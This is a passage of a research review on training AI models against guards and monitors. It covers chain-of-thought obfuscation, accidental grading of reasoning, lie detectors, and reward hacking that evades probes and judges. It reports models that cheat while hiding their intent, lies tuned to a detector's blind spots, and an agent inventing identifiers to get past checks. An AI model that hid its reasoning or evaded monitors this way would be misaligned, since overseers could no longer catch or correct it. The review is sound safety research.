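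Other researchers are also moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", which counts any response that OpenAI's policies allow and now also covers the actions of agents. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well on these safety tests as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could be safe by refusing everything, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges, so OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals. It found fewer of them in GPT-6 Astra.

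## Penalising what a monitor reads in a model's reasoning

The rewards in the last section were mostly based on a model's final answers. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a guard can score that too. The Qwen Team included this reasoning in its guard-only reward but tested only whether the answers were safer, not whether the reasoning still showed what the model was doing.

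Developers rely on a model's reasoning because it often reveals misbehaviour that is hard to see in the answer. A model that is about to cheat on a programming task may write that it plans to, even if the finished code looks ordinary. Researchers usually call a guard that looks for such signs a monitor. If training penalises the model whenever the monitor flags something, the model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the plan or by leaving it out of the reasoning.

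### Less cheating, then hidden cheating

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. GPT-4o, a less capable model, checked its reasoning for plans to cheat and caught far more cheating than when it looked only at what the model did.

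The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With light pressure, the model cheated less and became more capable. With more training against the monitor, the model still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention, so the monitor stopped catching it. As Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Baker and colleagues had an independent record of which answers involved cheating, which they used only for evaluation.

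In simplified form, the reward is

r = R(y) − λM(z)

where R(y) is the score for the answer, M(z) is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. A larger λ makes open cheating less attractive but does nothing about silent cheating, for which M(z) is 0.

An invented example shows why behaviour might improve at first and get worse later. Suppose a passing answer scores 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, a cheat always passes, and the penalty for cheating openly in the reasoning is 1 point. An honest attempt then scores 0.4 on average, an open cheat scores 0 and a silent cheat scores 1. If the model has only ever cheated openly, honest work now scores best, so cheating falls. But the model keeps trying new answers during training, and once a few of them cheat silently, training makes those more common because they score highest.

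Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on reasoning, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour, a loss they call a "monitorability tax". Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, similarly recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of reasoning, because it may be fragile.

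### An accidental test at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

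If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number that the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught all of those and no others would have recorded 10% fewer hacks, even though the total had risen. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor.

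In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, references to hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, because models often hack more as reinforcement learning goes on, with or without a monitor.

### How much pressure it takes

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, but an automated check found that the company had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The graders, language models that score another model's attempts at a task, had received the reasoning along with the rest of the transcript. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage.

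The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that measure. Redwood Research says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

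The remaining concern is about things a model mentions very rarely. Suppose the model referred to a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The penalty would have applied to about 15 attempts in a million. (The review's figure is 150 in a million, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could have learned to stop mentioning that desire while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research argues that companies now use so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it might exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on this question. It estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly worrying.

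OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one graded more samples than the accident affected in any released model. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. This is reassuring about those properties, but a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts may respond differently.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger share of its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's attempts near the end of its training. Exposure pressures a model to conceal its reasoning only to the extent that the grader's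 scores depend on that reasoning, so the 8% figure alone doesn't show how much these models learned to conceal.

### From answers to reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training pressure on a model's answers can also change its reasoning. Training on a rewrite guardrail's output could therefore affect the reasoning, even though the guardrail usually edits only answers. One cause is generalization. Because the same weights produce both answers and reasoning, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

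The other cause is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a guard reads only answers. It flags 60% of those that follow an openly stated plan to cheat but 30% of those that follow reasoning without one, perhaps because the model repeats some of its reasoning in the answer. Reasoning without a stated plan then leads to higher scores, so training makes it more common even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

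*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the concealment that models learned from pressure on their answers carried over to tasks outside the training. Redwood Research thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. Redwood has the same concern about training new models on older models' output, because a new model could inherit reasoning that is already hard to monitor.

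Fine-tuning on a guardrail's log could add to the problem. If the log pairs a model's original reasoning with an edited answer that departs from it, a model trained on the log might learn that its reasoning need not match its answer. If the editor also cleans up the reasoning, the model learns to imitate reasoning that no longer explains the draft. Training on the answers alone avoids both problems, although the model could still generalize from safe-looking answers to safe-looking reasoning. Drori and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how large these effects would be in fine-tuning.

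More capable models may find concealment easier. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Improving the underlying model also lets it do more without writing any reasoning, which would leave a monitor with less to read. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

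Developers may not notice this control when it first appears. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark that measures it, but that the benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model.

### Detectors that made models more honest

Training against a detector does not always teach concealment. Cundy and Gleave trained a language model to answer questions about background information that it might have a reason to hide. In one example, an app's assistant has a record of the app recommending unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant can either honestly admit the problem or deceive the finance chief by denying it.

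A lie detector helped to label the training data. It was a simple classifier that read the original model's internal activity. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, the truth was worth 1, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If R is the detector's recall, a model that lied without regard to the detector would earn an average of

2(1 − R) − R = 2 − 3R

An honest answer earns 1 point. Indiscriminate lying should earn the same on average when the detector catches a third of lies, and less when it catches more. But after reinforcement learning with a detector that had a recall of 57%, 93% of the model's answers were lies. Indiscriminate lying would have earned 0.29 points per answer, so the model had evidently learned which lies the detector missed. When the detector's recall was 95%, 8% of the model's answers were lies.

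The training method also affected how often the model lied, as did the detector's recall. When Cundy and Gleave trained the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts, it lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall. This gave the model less opportunity to discover what the detector missed, as does training it to imitate a guardrail's log. Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped. At a recall of about 70%, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought lying close to zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. This helps only if the starting model is honest, as it was here.

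Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success with a system that resembles a rewrite guardrail. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag doubtful claims in the model's drafts. The model then chose whether to keep, withdraw or correct each claim. Other probes scored how well it had withdrawn or corrected false claims, and these scores formed part of the reward.

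With the whole system running, Gemma-3-12B-IT made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes on its own. Another 35 came from the model writing more carefully after the system inserted corrections into its unfinished answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not improved by becoming vague.

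Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged which claims were false. It had also labelled the probes' training data, so the probes may share its mistakes. But Prasad and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand.

Prasad and colleagues think it helped that the reward probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could affect that activity only by changing its text. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave also used the original model's activity, and their model still learned to lie undetected. But their reward favoured undetected lies over the truth, whereas Prasad and colleagues' model could earn its reward by correcting claims properly. Prasad and colleagues conclude that correcting claims was easier to learn than fooling the probes, though they say this might change with more training.

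### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A developer can also discard a flagged answer instead of penalising it, so that the answer has no direct effect on training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two methods. The model in the study, Qwen3-4B, wrote no reasoning, so the monitors judged its answers, as a guardrail would.

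In the main experiment, the model solved programming problems but could cheat by replacing the tests. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. In the standard version, it lost 3 points if the monitor flagged its answer. Training compares each answer's score with the average score for the same problem. The table shows this comparison for four invented answers, leaving out a later step that rescales the differences.

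| Answer | Score with a penalty | Difference from average | Score with discarding | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Honest, passes | 3.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 | +1 |
| Cheats, monitor flags it | 0.5 | −1.5 | discarded | none |
| Cheats, monitor misses it | 3.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 | +1 |

Penalising a flagged cheat trains the model away from it and towards a cheat the monitor missed, so the model learns directly from the difference between them. Discarding the flagged cheat removes the training against it, but the missed cheat still scores above average and becomes more common.

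Wong and colleagues got results similar to what this example suggests. When they used penalties, most runs ended with the model cheating, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model acting as a judge. Against the probe, the model first adopted kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe detected less. Discarding flagged answers prevented the change in internal activity but did not stop all the cheating. With the judge, discarding brought no benefit. The judge result is more relevant to rewrite guardrails because most of their guards also read text.

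When the judge penalised cheating, cheating answers more often included material that made them look legitimate. For example, 29% of cheats had an explanation after the code, up from 5% without a monitor. But each of these features was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so none explains much of the judge's failure by itself.

The evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three others. A developer who used one of those three as an independent check would have missed much of the cheating.

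Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these monitors controlled cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. When the simulated monitor was 90% accurate, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

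At that rate of false alarms, cheating earns more reward than honest work only if the monitor's recall drops below 75%. A real monitor's recall can fall as the model finds its blind spots, whereas disguising answers doesn't lower the recall of a monitor whose errors are random. A monitor's accuracy before the model is trained against it is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward.

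Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger ones stopped it more often, but with probes they also tended to cause more of the change in internal activity. In one set-up with a doubled penalty, 40% of the runs collapsed, with the model writing only wrong answers.

Making the problems easier reduced cheating even without a monitor, probably because the model could get more reward by solving them honestly. All the unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on easier ones.

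Wong and colleagues then tested two combinations of methods on two other tasks. Both combinations used easier problems and more sensitive monitors, but one used a probe with discarding and the other used a more capable judge. In a medical chat, where the model had learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis, both combinations reduced this to the level of a model trained without any reward for it. In a biography-writing task, where the model had learned to invent facts, the more capable judge eliminated the problem. The probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points, slightly less than it would have with a penalty instead of discarding.

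Developers can also keep a monitor out of training and use it only to raise alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose layers include probes, a reviewing model and human responders, so that people can intervene before an incident escalates.

### Reversing learned concealment

Anwar and colleagues tried to make a model's reasoning informative again after the model had learned to conceal cheating. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. This model cheated in 86.3% of its answers, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheats.

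Their method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict. The model writes several pairs of reasoning, z, and answer, o, for each problem, x. The reward for each pair is

r = (1 / length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′))]

where the average covers all the reasoning, z′, that the model wrote for that problem. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the part in brackets is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning is so generic that it fits every answer equally well, that part is 0.

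A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular cheats. The full method discourages this with a second term, which penalises changes in the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning.

The table converts the average results into numbers per 1,000 answers. They are approximate, because results varied between runs.

| Model | Cheats | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | False alarms | Correct solutions |
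|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 863 | 12 | 851 | 4 | 112 |
| Without the second term | 107 | 58 | 49 | 179 | 207 |
| Full method | 266 | 99 | 167 | 29 | 486 |

Without the second term, recall rose from 1.4% to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of non-cheating answers, so about three in four of its alarms would be false. With the full method, recall reached only 37.4%, but the monitor flagged 3.9% of non-cheating answers. The full method left more cheats undetected but produced more than twice as many correct solutions. In both versions, missed cheats fell mostly because the model cheated less, though the remaining cheats were also easier to detect.

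Anwar and colleagues also tested the full method on a customer-support model that had learned concealment without any penalty on its reasoning. The model had been trained on invented documents that first taught it to hide product defects, then described a monitor and a threat of shutdown if its reasoning revealed the concealment. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After recovery training, the figures were 24.5% and 93.1%, so undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to under 2%.

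This recovery was incomplete too, since the model had denied only 0.7% of defects before it trained on the documents. In both experiments, researchers had deliberately produced the concealment. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method works on concealment that develops unintentionally in more capable agents, or whether its benefits would last through another round of training against a monitor.

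## What the cases share and where they differ

Anwar and colleagues could retrain a model that had learned to conceal its cheating, but a mail provider can't retrain a spammer. Other differences among the seven cases help explain why some guards mainly reduced harm and others led to evasion. In the table, people gain from the harm if they profit from or enjoy it, and a model gains if the harm raises its training score.

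| Case | Who or what gets the verdict | Attempts | Does anything optimise against the guard? | Gains from the harm? | Cost of disguise | Independent check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | The sender, by watching inboxes | Unlimited | Yes, the senders | Yes | Low for wording, higher for headers | Recipients' complaints | Senders dropped many tricks and moved to others |
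| Malware | The author, from a scanner | 100,000 a month for $30 | Yes, the authors | Yes | Low for the file, high for what it does | Later analysis and victims' reports | Authors tested files before release |
| Online comments | The writer | One retry, or free choice | Some writers | Some writers | Low | Human raters and moderators | Some improvement, and about a quarter of edits were disguises |
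| Agents that retry | The agent, often with a reason | Three in OSGuard | Only within the session | Only as a shortcut | Varies | A test of the computer's final state | Little change |
| Training on rewrites | The model, through its training data | None during a round | Weakly, more over many rounds | Only if selection favours it | The disguise must already be in the log | Human judges | Real but partial improvement |
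| Verdict as reward | The model, through its score | Many thousands | Yes, the training | Only if something else rewards it | Low once found | Other guards, some human ratings | Less harm, many refusals, some signs of evasion |
| Penalty on reasoning | The model, through its score | Many thousands | Yes, the training | Yes, where cheating scores well | Almost none | Separate records of cheating | Less cheating at first, then hidden cheating |

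Evasion was most common where harmful behavior was rewarded and easy to disguise, as it was for spammers, malware authors and models that scored well by cheating. The number of attempts alone doesn't explain this. Qwen3-4B had many chances to find a disguise under the guard-only reward, but it refused because a refusal earned the full reward.

Seven cases can't establish a rule, since they differ in many ways at once. Researchers who study reward hacking also tend to choose tasks where a model can cheat, so their results probably overstate how often evasion occurs in ordinary training.

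### When hiding costs less than removing

Strategic classification is the study of how people change what a classifier measures in order to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, f, which gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A second player, Contestant, starts with an input x and may change it to any y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximises

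f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

In one of their examples, a school wants to use the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. If each book costs 0.05, a family will buy up to 39 books to get a child admitted, but not 40. The school can therefore require 139 books and admit exactly the families that started with at least 100. But a qualified family with 110 books then has to buy 29 it doesn't need. A stricter guard similarly burdens harmless writers, who may not even know that they need to change anything.

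Hardt and colleagues tried the idea on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a link or phone number but loses almost nothing by changing the number of words. A classifier built on this assumption beat a standard one once spammers made even small changes. These changes were simulated, so the result doesn't show how real spammers would react. But real spammers also changed their wording more readily than their distribution networks.

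In this model, Jury should judge Contestant by the original input, so accepting a spammer who has genuinely removed the spam counts as a mistake. A guardrail should accept that text. Its operator therefore needs to compare two costs: R, the cost to the writer of removing the harm, and H, the cost of hiding it. If passing is worth V, the writer ends up with

V − R by removing the harm

V − H by hiding it

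0 by giving up

Suppose passing is worth 10 points to each of two people. An angry commenter loses little by deleting an insult (R = 1) and would find it slightly more trouble to disguise (H = 2). Deleting leaves 9 points and disguising leaves 8, so the commenter deletes the insult. A spammer can easily disguise a sales pitch (H = 1), but a message without the pitch earns almost nothing (R = 9). Disguising leaves 9 points and deleting leaves 1, so the spammer disguises the pitch. Either person would give up if R and H were both above 10.

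If the commenter discovers that asterisks get past the guard, H might fall to 0.5, and the commenter would switch to keeping the insult and disguising it. Showing people a rewrite can lower both H and R. It lowers R by giving them a clean version to use, and it lowers H by revealing which words the guard reacted to. The effect on behaviour depends on which falls further, and that will vary from person to person.

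An operator can discourage hiding by auditing some of the texts that pass. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) add such audits to the model in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. If an audit catches a disguise with probability q and the writer loses L when caught, the expected cost of hiding rises from H to H + qL. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught exaggerating. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of exaggerating is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant exaggerates. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

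For a model in training, these quantities are measured in lost reward. Under the guard-only reward, R was zero because the model lost no reward by refusing. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiment, R was high because the model often failed when it worked honestly. When the problems were easier, R was lower and the model cheated less. A model that can carry out a plan without writing it down loses almost no reward by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning, which helps explain why penalties on reasoning led to hidden cheating.

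The formula can mislead if q is a guard's average recall, because the evasions it catches least often can matter more than the average. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught enough lies on average to make indiscriminate lying unprofitable, but the language model found lies that the detector missed, for which q was close to zero. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model gives each way of faking its own detection rate, and the applicant uses whichever is least burdensome after counting the risk.

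Keeping the guard secret might help operators keep H high, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its decisions. Secrecy probably helped some spam filters for a while, but it can't help when the guard supplies the reward, because training then passes the guard's verdicts to the model.

### Checks that reward real improvement

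Removing the harm can be the better choice even when every disguise takes little effort, provided that removing it satisfies several checks at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student graded on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. If the teacher counts only the test, an hour of cheating on it earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the teacher counts both equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points, while an hour of either kind of cheating still earns 3.

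Changing the weights doesn't always work. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. The student can get the same points from 20 minutes of each kind of cheating, with 20 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can then get the student to study.

They assume that the student knows the scheme and always benefits from a higher score. But a guard often gives only a pass or a fail, and writers may have to guess its rules. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to both situations.

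The lesson for guardrails is to combine checks with different blind spots. Presenting burglary instructions as a story might fool only one check, while deleting them satisfies all of them. Two language models may be too alike to use together in this way, since evasion learned against one judge in Wong and colleagues' experiment also worked on three others. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan instead tested such things as whether particular files still existed with the same contents, so their agent couldn't pass by describing a deletion in milder terms.

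However, we shouldn't expect to calculate a perfect guard. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some simple cost functions, but proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to classifiers that are only locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them. Both intractability results concern the hardest cases, so they don't rule out finding a good guard for a particular service.

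### Retraining a guard on the behaviour it caused

Operators retrain guards on recent texts, but writers may have adapted those texts to the previous guard. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

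Let θ be the guard's settings and D(θ) the texts that people or models write in response to them. Each round of retraining chooses

θ(next) = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ(current))

A guard has reached a stable point when retraining produces the same guard. No other available guard would then do better on the texts that this one causes people or models to write.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved, and writers don't react too strongly to small changes in the guard. Otherwise it may never settle. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjusted details such as their number of credit lines, retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A pass-or-fail guard could easily make writers react strongly, because a small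 change in its threshold can lead many of them to switch tactics at once. Some spammers apparently returned to old methods when SpamAssassin dropped rules against them, which looks more like a cycle than a settled state.

Even a stable guard may be a bad one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a simple version, the model is a single number, θ, and the data, z, are always 0.75θ. The error is

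θ²/2 − θz

which comes to −0.25θ² on the data that the model causes. Lower is better, so θ should be as far from zero as possible. But retraining treats z as fixed and sets θ equal to it, which multiplies θ by 0.75 each round. If θ starts at 1, it falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to 0. The error rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and finally 0, the worst possible value. At that point retraining changes nothing, so the model is stable.

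Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because it does well only on data it helped create. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's probabilities can match the outcomes it causes even when those outcomes are as bad as possible by the developer's own measure. These examples are deliberately extreme. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the stable model is close to the best one when people react only weakly to it.

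All of this assumes that whoever retrains the model learns the true outcomes, as a bank learns which of its borrowers repaid. But a guardrail's log may contain only the guard's own verdicts. An unsafe answer that the guard missed then enters the log as safe, and a guard retrained on that log learns to pass similar answers. Retraining could eventually produce a guard that agrees perfectly with its log and misses every disguised answer. Sangfor reduces this risk by searching for attacks that its guard has missed.

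### How far the comparison with spam and malware holds

In one respect, the history of spam and malware makes training on a guard's decisions look more dangerous than it is. Spammers and malware authors want money, so they keep looking for ways past a filter until it stops being profitable. A model in training has only the tendencies that training favours. If nothing in its training rewards harmful content, a disguised harmful answer has no advantage over a safe one, and the safe one is often easier to produce.

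But a developer can create such a reward by accident. Rewarding a model for passing programming tests also rewards it for cheating on them, and a model trained on answers that users liked may learn to give dangerous answers when users want them. Whether a model has an incentive like a spammer's depends on everything that affects its score, not just on the guard.

Training is worse in other respects. Scan4You's customers had to pay for verdicts and then work out what to change. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a verdict on every answer, and the training algorithm changes the model accordingly. A run can include a million answers, and a customer on Scan4You's monthly plan would have needed ten months to scan that many files.

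Content can also be disguised in more ways when nobody needs to read it. Disguised ransomware must still encrypt files, and disguised dangerous instructions must still make sense to the person who asked for them. But a model can carry out a plan to cheat without writing it down, if it doesn't need the written steps. The malware comparison therefore fits harmful answers better than it fits hidden reasoning.

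Developers have a great advantage over mail providers because they control the model as well as the filter. They can change the model's training data, reward and starting weights, or go back to an earlier version. Some learned concealment can also be reversed. In one version of Anwar and colleagues' recovery training, a customer-support model that had denied product defects completely stopped doing so in the test. But developers can use this control only if they notice the problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered only afterwards that they had exposed models' reasoning to graders.

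Developers can also give a model the same requests before and after training, which nobody could do with spammers. This removes much of the uncertainty about whether the guard caused a change.

People who use a guardrail are usually more like commenters than spammers. A user whose harmless request triggers the guard may only want an acceptable wording, and a student who clicks on one of Carolina Guide's suggested questions is using the system as its designers intended. The comparison with spammers fits the smaller group who gain from getting harmful content through.

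### What to log and what to train on

Operators should keep the raw draft beside its rewrite so that a reviewer can tell whether the editor removed the harm or only the words that revealed it. Twitter's researchers could count disguised edits because they had the original drafts. But this recommendation rests on reasoning and is untested, because none of these studies compared operators who keep both versions with operators who don't. The drafts may also contain passwords or personal details. An operator can limit that risk by masking those details, restricting access to the drafts and deleting them after a fixed period.

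There is fairly good evidence that at least one guard should play no part in training. The Qwen Team took this precaution with Qwen3-4B, and Lee and colleagues found apparent evasion of WildGuard only because they also used other judges. A good score from a separate guard still proves little, because that guard can share the first one's blind spots.

Two guards may disagree because their policies differ, not because a model is evading one of them. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard's judgments matched one public test set well but were too strict for another. An operator should therefore compare how often the guards disagree before and after training. If the operator trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the separate guard scores highest, that guard is no longer independent, because the choice favours versions that exploit its mistakes.

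People should also review a random sample of the answers that passed. Suppose 25 in every 1,000 of these are unsafe, as in the invented log after one round of training. A sample of 100 would contain two or three unsafe answers on average, and would have about an 8% chance of containing none. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, the operator needs a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling is therefore good at revealing common failures, but finding rare ones takes much more reviewing. An operator could also review answers on which two guards disagree, but should count those separately because they aren't representative.

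Good evidence supports human review as a way to measure. In Lee and colleagues' study, human review showed that automatic judges had greatly overstated one kind of missed harm. Whether it also deters models is untested. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's applicants behave better because they know how likely an audit is, but a model can't respond to a review that has no effect on its training. If reviewers' findings become part of the reward, the operator needs a second sample whose findings are kept out of it.

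More auditing isn't always better. Audits sometimes accuse honest people, and in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model the total benefit is greatest at the level of auditing that is just enough to deter faking. A company in the model that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks. Harsh penalties can also cause trouble in training, as they did in the runs that collapsed in Wong and colleagues' study.

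The evidence on limiting retries is mixed. In an experiment in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard stopped 13 actions that the user hadn't authorised, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to complete an authorised equivalent. The guard also wrongly stopped nine authorised actions, and none of those runs ended with the authorised result. Ending every task at the first block would have prevented the 12 recoveries.

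Other agents recover less well. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A checker stepped in to stop rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings fewer than 5% of runs reached the goal without breaking a rule. In many violations, a model invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check, which is in effect evasion, whether or not the model learned it from being blocked.

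That experiment also shows that a retry limit needs a safe fallback. The agent had three attempts at each step, and the software accepted the last one even if the checker still objected. This kept the experiment's conversation going, but in a real service it would let a persistent agent through. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better fallback, in which the guard permanently blocks the action once the agent runs out of retries and sends a person the full history of attempts and feedback. None of these experiments compared retry limits to see which led to the least evasion, so the best number of retries is unknown.

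Finally, operators should filter a log before training on it, using something other than the guard that produced it. That guard has already passed the unsafe answers that matter most, so running it again would remove few of them. The strongest evidence comes from *Countdown-Code*, where removing the cheats a first filter had missed prevented later cheating. But cheating on a programming problem is easier to define than harm in ordinary conversation.

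A filter's published accuracy may not hold on a new log. A guard called DeAction scored 84% on its developers' benchmark but 58% on one built by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, where it caught only 21% of unsafe actions. An operator should therefore have people label part of the log and test the filter on that part first. Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could leave in the log the kind of hidden trait that a model passed on through strings of numbers. Mixing in human-written answers might dilute such traits, but that is also untested on a guardrail's log.
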